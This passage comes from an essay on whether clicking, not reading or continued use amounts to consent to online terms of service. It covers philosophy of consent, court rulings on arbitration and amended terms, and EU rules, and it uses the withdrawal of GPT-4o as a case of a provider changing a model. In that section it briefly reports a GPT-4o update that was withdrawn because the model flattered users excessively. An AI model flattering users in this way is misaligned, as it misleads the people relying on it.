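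Chomanski and Lauwaert say in a footnote that they are not defending long and difficult policies, which they regard as a separate question from whether consent is valid. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the questions are connected, because a company that makes its terms too burdensome to read is controlling what its users know. That seems right, at least for a company that could have stated the surprising clauses in two lines. If it did so and a user ignored them, her ignorance would look much more like a choice. The two lines also wouldn't violate her right not to know. Chomanski and Lauwaert accept that a small pop-up summary interferes too little to violate that right, though they suggest that making customers pass a comprehension test might. The warning box that Ayres and Schwartz propose would therefore be compatible with the right.

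The right to refuse information probably also doesn't extend to terms that nobody could anticipate. Suppose a patient tells her surgeon to do whatever the operation needs and to spare her the details, and he removes a healthy kidney and sells it. He can't defend himself by saying she asked not to know, because she only declined to hear about her treatment, and taking the kidney wasn't part of it. A person who refuses information frees the other party from having to provide it, but doesn't permit anything more by refusing. The photo app's subscriber can therefore decline to hear how the company stores her pictures without agreeing to give up her car.

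The right not to know supports unread consent to data collection better than unread consent to arbitration. The Pew figures help the argument because users broadly know that companies track them, but the figures don't measure whether users know that they can't sue. A patient can also safely remain ignorant partly because her doctor is supposed to be looking after her. Barnett's friend with the sealed envelope had good intentions too, whereas the company is on the other side of the bargain from the user.

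### What ordinary people count as consent

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked whether people think consent requires a good decision or only the ability to make one. Participants read short stories in which a character says yes. In one version, the character thinks carefully and chooses what suits their values. In another, they are able to do this but don't, and in a third, they are unable to. Participants then rated statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent", and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 (least valid) to 7 (most valid).

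| Experiment | People analysed | Able, and thought it through | Able, but didn't | Not able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search | 364 | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery on an ankle | 384 | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet | 153 | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two experiments, participants rated careless consent about as valid as careful consent, provided the person was able to think the decision through. This held in the ankle experiment even though the story said the careless patient would have refused if he had thought properly. Participants gave lower ratings every time the person lacked the ability to think the decision through.

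The ankle experiment included a version that comes close to not reading. Marvin looks at a text message while the doctor explains the main risks and benefits. He realises that he has missed something and could ask the doctor to repeat it, but says yes without asking. The rating for his consent fell between those for the careful patient and the incapable one. It was closer to the incapable patient's, but not statistically distinguishable from either. The researchers suggest that participants may have had the medical norm of informed consent in mind, or that the result was due to chance.

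The exclusions also call for some caution. The researchers dropped everyone who failed comprehension questions about the story, which removed about half of the people in the bracelet experiment and, in the first experiment, nearly two in five of those who read about the able but careless character. With everyone included, the careless and careful characters in the first experiment scored almost the same (5.91 and 5.87), so the main result doesn't depend on the exclusions.

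A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, suggests that these findings explain how courts can bind people to forms they could have read and didn't. The reviewer warns against extending the results too quickly to contracts and against deriving norms from psychology, and both warnings seem right. None of the stories involves terms of service. Marvin missed the risks of an operation he knew he was agreeing to, whereas the subscriber didn't know an arbitration clause existed. In a closer story, the surgeon would treat Marvin's ankle and then produce a form, signed but unread, that also allowed him to operate on the knee.

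Popular opinion may be too quick to treat an agreement as valid consent. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers found that people tend to regard an agreement as consensual even if the other side got it by lying about something important, such as the product a customer was buying. Few lawyers or philosophers would accept that. The experiments are better evidence of why courts' rulings seem acceptable to many people than of whether the rulings are right.

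### Having no alternative

The subscriber can't bargain over the arbitration clause, and rival apps may have the same one. Kim thinks this makes consent less voluntary. She holds that consent needs an outward sign, knowledge and voluntariness, and that each must be stronger the more an act threatens the person's future autonomy.

One of Kim's own examples shows how hard it is to base the objection on a lack of alternatives. A patient doesn't want open-heart surgery but agrees to it because he may die otherwise. Kim calls his consent defective because his circumstances are coercive. But a surgeon who operates with his agreement does nothing wrong, and it would be cruel to turn him away because he is too ill to choose freely. If his consent is good enough to permit the surgery, a lack of alternatives can't by itself invalidate consent.

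When consent is invalid, the cause is usually something the other party does, such as coercion. Millum and Bromwich describe coercion as control through an illegitimate and believable threat of harm. In *Coercion* (1987), a standard work on the subject, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer compares what will happen to a person if she refuses with what she is entitled to. She faces a threat if refusing will leave her worse off than that, and an offer, perhaps an ungenerous one, if refusing will leave her where she was.

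Suppose the only ferry to an island charges three times what the crossing is worth. A passenger who pays has made a bad bargain, but she has agreed to it. If the captain stops halfway and demands the same amount again, her second payment isn't voluntary, because he is threatening to withhold a crossing she has already bought.

The photo app is like the ferry before it leaves the harbour. The company owes the woman nothing until she signs up, so by refusing she loses nothing she already has. The 23andMe customers had already paid when they saw the terms, so refusing cost them money. Someone may also be entitled to a service available only through an app, such as messages from her child's school. Refusing then deprives her of something she has a right to, though her complaint may be against the school.

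The difference between unfair terms and terms nobody agreed to matters for the remedy. A ferry passenger who paid too much can complain that the fare was unfair, and a government could reasonably cap it, but she can't claim that the ferry company took her money without permission. Similarly, a legislature could ban arbitration clauses in consumer contracts because people can't avoid them and get little in return, without having to show that nobody had agreed to them.

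### No consent, and consent that is no excuse

None of these writers discusses the photo app. The table applies their views to it and shows what the company may do under each one if nothing else is wrong with the contract.

| View | Charge $5 a month | Insist on arbitration | Claim the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Doubtful, as one gap spoils the whole consent | No | No |
| Millum and Bromwich | Yes | Only if she had some idea what she was giving up | No |
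| Chomanski and Lauwaert | Yes | Presumably, if her not reading was a real choice | No, because the right doesn't allow serious harm to others |
| Kim | Yes | No, because the consent is defective | No |
| Ability to decide is enough | Yes | Probably | Untested |

The "no" in the last column means that the subscriber did not consent to the clause, so a company that acted on it would wrong her just as much as if she had never visited the site. Someone who acts without consent can sometimes be excused for an honest mistake. Millum and Bromwich allow that a doctor whose patient misheard her may be blameless if the doctor had no reason to suspect it. A company that wrote the clause and put it where hardly anyone looks doesn't have that excuse.

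In other cases the consent is real but doesn't excuse what the other side did, as in the bracelet experiment. Jessica is in hospital, and her friend Sam asks if he may sell a bracelet she treasures and split the money. In one version her mind is clear, but she says yes without thinking. Sam suspects that she will regret it and sells the bracelet to a stranger. Of the people who read this version, 57% thought the stranger now owned the bracelet, compared with 21% of those who read a version in which medication had left Jessica unable to decide. But the first group still thought Sam had acted wrongly, rating the sale's moral acceptability at an average of 2.43 out of 7.

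If the subscriber did consent to arbitration, her position may be like Jessica's. She can't say that the company had no permission, but she can object that it counted on her not looking. Kim describes a case with much higher stakes than $5 a month. William Good was left quadriplegic after a crash in a car he had ordered through Uber. A court sent his claim to arbitration because he had ticked a box agreeing to Uber's terms, although the waiver of his right to sue did not appear on that screen. Kim argues that it should have appeared beside the box. Even someone who thinks Good consented can agree with her, because a company can owe people more care than valid consent requires.

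Millum and Bromwich imagine a man named Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. He barely skims the form and asks no questions. They think that his consent may be valid but that enrolling him would still be wrong, because researchers have a duty to help people decide well, and that duty grows with the stakes. An ordinary seller owes its customers much less help, but it also owes them more when the stakes are higher.

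A photo app can't negotiate with every subscriber, but it could make its arbitration clause much less doubtful by putting one readable sentence about arbitration next to the button, as Roblox did. Some subscribers will know that online terms often keep disputes out of court, and they can fairly be said to have accepted that. Others have no idea, and the company can't tell from a click which subscribers know. Kim contrasts consumer cases with *The Bremen v. Zapata* (1972), in which an American and a German company had negotiated a contract to tow a drilling rig and agreed to settle disputes in London, so both sides knew what they were giving up.

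## Continued use as consent

The photo app's subscriber pressed a button, but many companies rely only on a sentence such as "By continuing to use this service you agree to our terms." Some show it to visitors who never sign up, an arrangement called browsewrap, and others send it to existing customers when the terms change. Agreement given by conduct, silence or staying is called tacit consent. Philosophers have argued about it for more than three centuries, mostly in connection with governments, because very few citizens have ever explicitly agreed to be governed.

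### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The English philosopher John Locke held that only a person's own consent can make him subject to a government. In sections 119 to 122 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he therefore had to explain why people who had never declared their consent should obey the law. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a country tacitly consents to its laws, so in effect being in the country is enough. Owning land counts, and so does lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

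Locke limited what tacit consent could do. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so a landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and join another country, whereas someone who has expressly joined a country normally can't leave it. A visitor who lives quietly under a country's laws has to obey them but does not become a member.

Terms that count continued use as consent treat a website like Locke's highway, where travelling on the road counts as tacit consent to the government's laws. But on Locke's account, using the site would create only duties that last as long as the use. A company that wanted a permanent licence to a customer's photographs, for instance, would need her express agreement.

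The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked this kind of argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but that governments almost never had it. He argued that people can tacitly consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice, and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. He also found it strange that everyone was supposed to have given a consent that hardly anyone knew about.

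Even someone who knows he may leave might be unable to. Hume gives the example of a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He argues that saying the peasant freely chooses to stay is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the master's authority by remaining there, though he would have to jump into the ocean and drown to leave.

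According to Hume, the truest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. A web user is more like this foreigner than like a peasant born in the country, because the user also comes from outside. But unlike the foreigner, almost no web user knows the terms before arriving.

### When silence counts as agreement

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons works out when staying or saying nothing counts as consent. He imagines a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. The chairman asks for objections and nobody speaks. The members have agreed just as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Their consent is tacit because they expressed it by staying silent.

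Silence works in this way only under five conditions:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so.
3. She can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

Silence would not count as consent if the chairman asked objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, or if tradition allowed members to object only by turning a back handspring. But Simmons doesn't think a member's silence would stop counting as consent because she was shy or feared that the chairman might not give her a lift to the station, so the fifth condition rules out consent only when objecting would have severe consequences.

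By this standard, Locke's travellers have not consented, because nobody has presented them with a choice. Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with acts that merely "imply" it, such as conduct showing that a person would have agreed if asked. Section 211(3) of the Restatement depends on a similar hypothetical, and even confidence that the signer would have agreed does not show that the signer did.

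Others have defended tacit consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can overturn. This is sensible for silent board members. But a presumption is reasonable only if it is usually right, and the research on reading suggests that for website terms it would usually be wrong. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. On a website, that definition would favour the company because few people protest about terms of service, but they can hardly protest about terms they haven't noticed.

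Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, objected that people can consent without intending to take on an obligation. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives his example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors go in to enjoy themselves and don't intend to bind themselves. Raz therefore requires only that a person act in the belief that her act will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because she believes this, and that observers will understand it that way. His definition fits a visitor who reads the notice and walks in, but not one who never saw it.

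### "By continuing to use this service you agree"

Suppose a man finds a recipe site through a search engine, and each page carries a notice at the bottom that continued use counts as agreement to the site's terms. A photo app shows the same notice in a banner to a subscriber who has stored three years of pictures there.

**Knowing that there is a choice.** A website visitor will probably never scroll down to the sentence saying that using the site means accepting its terms. Some companies put that sentence only in the terms themselves, which is worse, because he would have to open the terms to learn that he had already accepted them. A subscriber who is shown a banner about the terms is more likely to notice, but she may close it without reading it. The company can't tell from continued use whether either of them knows about the terms, because people who know and people who don't behave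 the same way.

When a chairman pauses for objections, people at the meeting have time and a way to object, so their silence can count as consent. A website that treats continued use as consent usually has no such pause, and visitors who want to read the terms before deciding have to keep using the site to do it. Usually they can object only by leaving, and they aren't told that closing the page counts as refusing.

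The word "continuing" doesn't settle when the man agrees. He might have agreed when he opened a second recipe, or after a minute, or he might agree only if he comes back tomorrow. A company could easily fix this by giving a date.

For continued use to count as consent, it must be easy to object by leaving. Closing a recipe page takes a second. A subscriber to a photo storage service has to download her pictures and find somewhere else to keep them, which may take an afternoon and is a nuisance, but is not very difficult.

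**Tolerable consequences.** The man loses a recipe, while the subscriber may lose shared albums, and perhaps her pictures too if the company makes them hard to retrieve.

The man hasn't consented, mainly because he doesn't know that anyone is asking him to. The subscriber might know she has a choice, but she would lose more than he would by refusing. This pattern is probably common, since the services that can reliably notify their users are often those where people have an account and something stored in it.

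### Use alone in court

*Perkins v. Rugs.com* (October 2026) tested whether use alone amounts to consent when refusing is easy. Two consumers alleged that the carpet shop had claimed in emails that a Memorial Day sale was ending soon, when it ran for several more days. Rugs.com sought arbitration, arguing in part that its terms bound anyone who used the website.

The Ninth Circuit applied Washington State contract law, which bases agreement on outward conduct, and required the company to prove that an agreement existed. It rejected the argument that use alone showed consent. According to National Law Review, the court cited its own decision in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) in saying that courts consistently decline to enforce terms that visitors can find only through a link.

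Visitors can easily leave a carpet shop's website, so the case shows that even when leaving is easy, use is not agreement if the visitor has no reason to think that staying means anything. The court still requires less than Simmons, who says the person must be aware of the choice. Under *Berman*, a clear notice and a clear click can substitute for that awareness. The ruling also leaves open the possibility that terms bind someone who only uses a site, if the company can prove that she actually knew of them.

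Three months earlier, a federal trial court in California had sent a customer's case against the tool retailer Harbor Freight to arbitration. Goldman's *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration* describes the site's banner, which treated pressing "Reject All Cookies" or continuing to browse as acceptance of the site's terms. The customer had not separately disputed having agreed, so the order is weak evidence that such a banner works. Judged by Simmons's conditions, the banner is worse than relying on silence, because it counts a refusal of cookies as consent to the terms.

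### What it costs to leave

The political theorist Joseph Tussman thought that a state could make residence count as consent by formally asking its citizens to choose between staying and emigrating. He argued that calling this choice involuntary because emigration is unpleasant confuses convenience with necessity. Simmons doubted that this would work, even if the state helped poor people to leave, because emigrants can take their possessions but not what most people value above all, their home, family and friends.

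Leaving an online service is nearly always easier than leaving a country, because the user keeps her home, language and neighbours. But she may be unable to move some of what she has built up on the service. In Plato's *Crito*, which Simmons quotes, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who disliked the city could go elsewhere without losing his property. A photo app that lets customers download their pictures in an ordinary format meets this standard. Contacts are harder to move, because a subscriber can copy her relatives' phone numbers but can't take the family's group chat unless everyone else moves too. A designer who finds clients through her reviews on one site may lose part of her income if she closes her account.

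These costs affect what a company can infer from the fact that someone stayed. Let *v* be what the service is worth to her over the next year compared with the best alternative, *t* the harm she expects from the terms, and *L* the cost of leaving. Staying gives her *v* − *t* and leaving gives her −*L*, so she will stay as long as

*t* ≤ *v* + *L*

Suppose an app is worth $60 more to a subscriber than its nearest rival. When she was a new customer with nothing stored, she would have accepted terms that cost her up to $60. If leaving would now cost her $200 in time and lost albums, she would put up with terms that cost her up to $260. People generally have more to lose by leaving the longer they use a service, so their staying becomes weaker evidence that they find the terms acceptable. This calculation also assumes that they know the terms.

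Simmons's fifth condition seems to conflict with the case of Kim's heart patient, whose consent is good enough although refusing would be disastrous for him. The difference may be that the patient says yes, so his doctor doesn't have to infer consent from inaction. Silence could mean agreement, fear, or having nowhere else to go, and the worse the consequences of objecting, the less anyone can tell from it. Simmons explains the condition differently, saying that consent has to be a free choice. But he allows that the conditions need not hold if the person somehow confirms that her silence means yes, and a company could ask for this confirmation with a button.

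Whether continued use counts as consent depends partly on which losses the company is responsible for. A subscriber's pictures belong to her, so a company that threatens to delete them unless she accepts its terms is like a ferry captain who stops halfway and demands a second fare. The company doesn't owe her the family's group chat, which stays on the app because her relatives choose to stay. Losing the chat may be a good reason for lawmakers to require that services work together, but it doesn't make the company's offer a threat.

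### Accepting benefits

Someone might defend the company by appealing to fairness instead of consent. The subscriber has enjoyed the service for three years, so it seems fair that she should accept its rules. Simmons thinks Locke was really relying on this kind of argument when he wrote about lodgers and travellers.

The modern form of the principle of fair play comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls. They argued that when a group of people restrict their own freedom under a scheme that benefits everyone in it, those who accept the benefits ought to do their share. Robert Nozick replied with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to play records and tell stories. He argued that a man who has sometimes enjoyed listening does not have to give up a day, because nobody may force a benefit on him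 and then demand something in return.

Simmons answers that this man received the benefits without accepting them. Simmons contrasts him with Jones, who angrily refuses to help his neighbours pay for a well and then takes water from it every night. Jones owes his share even if he shouts, each time he fills his bucket, that he will never join the scheme. He plainly hasn't consented, so his duty must come from something else.

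The subscriber seems closer to Jones than to Nozick's listener, since she opens the app to get what it offers and could easily avoid it. The fairness argument also has an advantage for the company, because a duty of fairness, unlike consent, can arise without the person realising it.

But Jones owes his duty to the neighbours who dug the well. A volunteer-run forum is a similar scheme, and someone who takes advice there and then floods it with advertisements treats the other members unfairly. The photo app, by contrast, is a business whose customers pay for what they get. Simmons makes much the same point about citizens, who tend to think they buy the benefits of government with their taxes rather than receive them from one another's efforts.

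A defender of arbitration clauses could reply that customers do cooperate, since each gives up class actions, which keeps the price low for all. On this view, a customer who goes to court anyway gets the low price without accepting the restriction. But on Simmons's account, people who have no common purpose and don't know they are cooperating are not in a cooperative scheme. Customers who have never heard of the clause aren't making a sacrifice for one another. Even in a real scheme, a member owes only her fair share, in proportion to her benefit, and a forum or photo company can't increase that share by adding a clause to its terms.

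## Terms the provider can change alone

All 100 companies in Boyack's study reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. A typical clause, from the film-rental chain Blockbuster's online service, let the company modify the terms "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice. Changes took effect as soon as Blockbuster posted them. Customers agreed to check the page periodically, and anyone who kept using the site accepted the current terms.

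Companies have sensible reasons to want some power to change their terms alone. Laws change, services gain features, and a company with millions of customers can't negotiate every amendment with each of them. But if a company can change any term at any time, it is hard to say what it has promised.

### Illusory promises

An illusory promise leaves the promisor free not to perform, so it can't serve as consideration. "I'll sell you my car on Friday if I still feel like it" is an example. Under section 77 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise that lets the promisor choose between alternatives generally counts as consideration only if each alternative would have been consideration by itself. A shop's promise to deliver a bicycle or a scooter would therefore generally count, but not a promise to deliver a bicycle or nothing.

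According to *Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a passage from Samuel Williston's contracts treatise reproduced on Chest of Books, only an unlimited option makes a promise illusory. A seller can therefore validly promise ten acres of average quality out of an 80-acre lot without saying which ten.

Suppose the photo app promises 100 gigabytes of storage for $5 a month and reserves the right to change any term at once. Read literally, that right lets the company reduce the storage to zero, so its promise does not bind it. The subscriber still owes $5 for a month in which the company stored her pictures, because consideration can be a performance as well as a promise, as section 71 provides in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*. The problem is more serious for an arbitration clause, where each side gives only a promise about future disputes. If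 the company can delete the clause whenever it would rather go to court, only the customer is committed to arbitrate.

Courts have dealt with this in two ways. Some read limits into the company's power, and others refuse to enforce the clause.

### Three rulings on changed terms

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the California Court of Appeal took the first approach. Starting in June 1992, the bank used a half-page insert in monthly statements to tell its credit-card customers that either side could now send any dispute to arbitration or to a court-appointed referee. Customers who kept using their accounts would be accepting this for "all past and future transactions". The original agreements let the bank change "any term, condition, service or feature" with only the notice the law required. After a 17-day trial, the trial judge ruled for the bank.

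The appeal court reversed, because the bank's power to change terms reached only subjects covered in the original contract. The bank could still alter interest rates, fees and grace periods, within the limits of good faith. But the original seven-page agreement didn't deal with how or where to settle disputes, so a customer had no reason to expect a change there. The court contrasted this with the case of a New York bank that had begun to require a bond from customers who lost their passbooks. That bank's rules had always required a passbook for withdrawals, so the bond was a new version of an old term. The court added that if the power had no such limits, customers could claim that the whole agreement was illusory.

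The four individual plaintiffs had read the insert and kept using their accounts, but this did not amount to assent, and the clause did not bind them. A waiver of jury trial has to be clear and unmistakable, and the court would not infer one from a customer's failure to close her account. It also thought the insert's wording played down what customers were losing.

*Badie* protects customers less now than it did in the 1990s. Most online terms already contain a clause on disputes, and a company that mentions every subject in its first version has an existing term to change on each. California courts have also accepted a new arbitration clause when customers had a real way to refuse it. In *Szetela v. Discover Bank* (2002), according to a ruling quoted by the legal research site Alexi, the cardholder could have refused by closing his account and paying off the balance.

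When Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone contract from AOL, it added extra charges, an arbitration clause, a class-action waiver and a choice of New York law, and posted the new contract only on its website. Douglas said nobody had told him. He paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site, and he used the service for four more years. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), usually called *Douglas v. Talk America*, the Ninth Circuit held that customers have no duty to keep checking whether the company has changed the contract, because a revised contract is only an offer, and nobody can accept an offer without knowing it exists.

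In a footnote, the judges noted that Douglas would have had to check the terms every day and compare every word with his old contract. Reading the terms of 50 online accounts every day, at ten minutes each, would take more than eight hours.

The ruling left two questions open. The judges wrote that continued use could show assent only after proper notice, but did not decide whether it would. The law firm Fenwick noted in a client alert (2007) that neither court had seen Douglas's original contract, which might have allowed Talk America to give notice on its website.

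Cathryn Harris and others sued Blockbuster for passing their rental choices to Facebook, which showed them to their friends. Blockbuster's customers had ticked a box certifying that they had read and agreed to its terms, which included an arbitration clause. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009), a federal trial court in Texas refused to send the case to arbitration. Judge Barbara Lynn found the clause illusory because nothing stopped Blockbuster from changing it and applying the new version to disputes that had already arisen. She considered that enough, even though Blockbuster had not tried to do so.

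She contrasted Blockbuster's terms with Halliburton's employee arbitration programme, which the Texas Supreme Court had upheld in 2002. The oil-services company could amend the programme, but not for disputes it already knew about. It could end the programme only after ten days' notice, and not for disputes that had arisen before then. A sentence or two setting similar limits would probably have saved Blockbuster's clause.

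Goldman (2009), in *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!*, calls Blockbuster's wording industry standard and warns that it could invalidate a company's other protections, such as caps on damages. That would follow from the logic of illusory promises. But customers could also lose the terms that help them if a court threw out the whole contract, which is a reason to prefer the Californian approach of reading limits into the clause. That approach, however, deters companies as little as striking out a single unconscionable term does.

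Courts don't always share Judge Lynn's suspicion of a provider's power to amend its terms. In March 2026 a federal judge sent one plaintiff's claim against Photobucket, a photo-storage company, to arbitration under its 2024 terms. The suit accuses Photobucket of illegally using more than 13 billion stored photos to train AI systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026), the judge reasoned that the terms in force when the plaintiff opened her account had notified her that the company could impose new ones. This reasoning treats the first click as advance agreement to any later terms, which is close to what the bank argued in *Badie*.

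### Two rulings from the same court

In August and September 2026, two judges of the federal trial court in Manhattan reached opposite results on updated terms.

*Baker v. Yahoo* was a privacy suit over Yahoo's advertising technology. Yahoo added an arbitration clause in 2018 and showed existing users a pop-up asking them to accept the new terms. It changed the clause twice in 2025, once with an email stating that continued use meant agreement and once with another pop-up. On August 26 the judge sent the five plaintiffs with active accounts to arbitration. As Mondaq describes the ruling, those who joined before 2018 agreed twice, by clicking "I Accept" or "Agree" on the pop-up and by using their accounts after the email.

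*Lanham v. MLB Advanced Media* concerned baseball tickets that disappeared from fans' accounts after a cyberattack. The company, Major League Baseball's digital arm, sought arbitration under its 2024 terms, citing emails and pop-ups that announced them and links on its sign-up and login screens. On September 30 the judge refused to send most of the claims to arbitration. Most of the plaintiffs had opened their accounts years before, and the company had not shown whether or when they saw a screen requiring them to accept the new terms, National Law Review reports. The terms also excluded disputes about users' privacy from arbitration, and the judge thought a break-in to an account fell within that exception.

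The cases differ mostly in what each company could prove. Yahoo could show that each plaintiff had accepted, while the baseball company could show only that it had sent and displayed announcements. *Baker* is weak evidence that an email followed by use is enough, since the people it bound had also clicked. Companies often lack such records. *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a February 2026 case in which PayPal failed to hold ten of twelve users of its shopping tool Honey to arbitration terms, partly because it could not show what its older sign-up pages had looked like.

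Six months before *Lanham*, the baseball company had benefited from the same 2024 terms in *Moore v. MLB Advanced Media*. In that case, 5,628 users wanted to arbitrate their video-privacy claims, and the company argued that the 2024 update had excluded such claims from arbitration. The users' statements didn't mention the update. National Law Review's *SWING AND MISS* (2026) reports that the judge treated most users' later visits to the company's sites or apps as support for finding that they had accepted the update, though she allowed limited further evidence. Bloomberg Law's *MLB Beats Mass-Arbitration Effort by Video-Privacy Claimants* (2026) reports that the update removed the arbitration agreement altogether, but the company's reliance on the 2024 terms in *Lanham* suggests that it removed only privacy disputes from arbitration.

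In both baseball cases, the side asking for arbitration had to prove that an agreement existed, and failed. That burden of proof may explain the results better than any settled view of whether visiting a site counts as agreeing to its terms.

*HBO Max Users Privacy Claims Divided Between Arbitration Providers* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) reports that, in a 2025 case about the streaming service HBO Max, users did not accept new terms merely by opening the platform to review them or by sending a letter rejecting them. Users who did nothing else after the notice stayed under their original agreement.

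Even if the user accepts an amendment, it may also not cover events that came before it. In the Harbor Freight cookie-banner case, Goldman notes, all of one plaintiff's relevant activity took place before the company added its arbitration clause. The court put her claims on hold rather than sending them to arbitration.

### What regulators require

Amendment cases are mostly about arbitration, because companies invoke arbitration clauses when customers sue. Changes to data terms can matter more, since a company may want to use information more broadly than it promised when collecting it. In February 2024, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosens its data practices, for example to train AI on customers' data, and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning was not a new rule, but the agency had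 already brought cases on this basis. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, which had collected customers' details under a promise not to share them and later rewrote the promise.

European law also regulates changes to the service itself. Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, applies when a company supplies a digital service over a period of time and alters it beyond what is needed to keep it as promised. The company may do so only if

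- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the consumer pays nothing extra; and
- the company informs her clearly.

If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably in advance, and she has 30 days to end the contract free of charge. She loses that right if the company lets her keep the unaltered version at no extra cost and it still works as promised. The contract must contain a clause allowing the change, but that clause is never enough on its own, so the article's protections apply whatever she clicked. A separate EU list of suspect terms covers clauses that let a company rewrite the contract.

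### Same text, different model

A provider can change an AI assistant a great deal without changing its terms. For example, it can replace the model that produces the answers while the window the user types into stays the same.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the usual model in ChatGPT, from the menu along with other older models. Users protested at once. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner and described the change as losing a friend. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get it back. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and users protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each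 day, but only paying customers could choose it, so the share among them must have been higher.

The American terms in force in August 2025, dated December 11, 2024, gave the protesters little to rely on. OpenAI could update both its terms and its services. It promised at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harmed users, and advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinued a service. Neither promise applied to the users' complaint, which was about the model, because the terms had not changed and ChatGPT was still running. The promises were still not illusory, since they committed OpenAI to something.

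Article 19 fits the situation better because it covers changes to the service. A European subscriber would have to show that losing GPT-4o harmed her use more than slightly. The directive's recitals call for an objective assessment, based on what is normal for services of the same type. Someone whose work depended on particular behaviour might succeed, but a preference for the old model's tone would be harder to measure. If the subscriber succeeded, her remedy would be to leave. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o to subscribers, it came closer to the article's alternative, which is to let them keep the old version.

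A provider could promise to keep a named model, but it could still change the model under the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. A promise to keep a model forever could also be dangerous, because a provider needs to be free to withdraw a model it believes is harmful. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides.

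Promises about conduct hold up better when a model is updated because they apply to whatever model is running. A provider might promise that its assistant will tell users when a recommendation is paid for. Models' answers vary, so a promise that the assistant will never fail to do this would soon be broken. The provider can more credibly promise to test each new model for this failure and to hold it back if it does worse than the old one.

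Persona, the assistant's manner and apparent character, is much harder to put into a contract. Few people could define the warmth they missed in GPT-4o precisely enough for a judge to check. The provider can instead promise to keep both the old and new models available for a set period, such as 90 days, unless there is a safety reason to withdraw one sooner. Users who were promised "plenty of notice" got 15 days, and they could hardly argue that this broke the promise, since it didn't specify a number.

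A company's commitment about data has to keep applying to whatever users handed over while it was in force. If a user uploaded her photos under a promise that the company would not train on them, the company should need her agreement before doing so, even if it releases a new model or changes its privacy policy.

Any promise the provider makes needs protection from the clause that lets the provider rewrite the terms. Halliburton's exemption for existing disputes is a workable model. The assistant's provider could agree not to change certain commitments for a fixed period, or for data it already holds, and to give notice before other changes take effect.

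Exit rights cover changes that nobody foresaw, so they are useful even when the provider has made detailed promises. A refund and a download of her files may be enough for the photo app's subscriber, because she can move her pictures elsewhere. Someone who leaves an AI assistant can take her transcripts, but another company's model will answer her differently. A few more months with the old model would probably help her more than a refund for the rest of the month.

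## Consent to the use of personal data

When a subscriber leaves a photo app, she can take her pictures with her, but the company may keep what it has learned about her. In the United States, the company will usually say that she agreed to this. Under the approach called notice and choice, a company posts a privacy policy describing what it does with personal data, and treats people as having consented if they keep using the service or fail to opt out. The best-known critique is *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, by the law professor Solove (2013). He calls the approach privacy self-management because the law gives each person some rights and leaves her to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every use of her data.

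### How notice became the American rule

A 1973 report by the US health department on computerised records proposed that organisations should be open about the records they keep, tell people about them, get consent before using data for a new purpose, let people correct errors and guard against misuse. As Solove points out, most later versions of these principles don't specify which data an organisation may collect or how it may use them, and they allow nearly anything if people are notified and consent.

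Websites began posting privacy policies voluntarily in the late 1990s, and the Federal Trade Commission supported them. In a 1998 report, the agency wrote that "choice easily can be exercised by simply clicking a box on the computer screen". It also began to treat broken promises in a privacy policy as deceptive trade practices. This gave the policies some force, although a company could limit its obligations by promising little. In 1999 Congress required financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. One survey found that 0.5% of bank customers had opted out.

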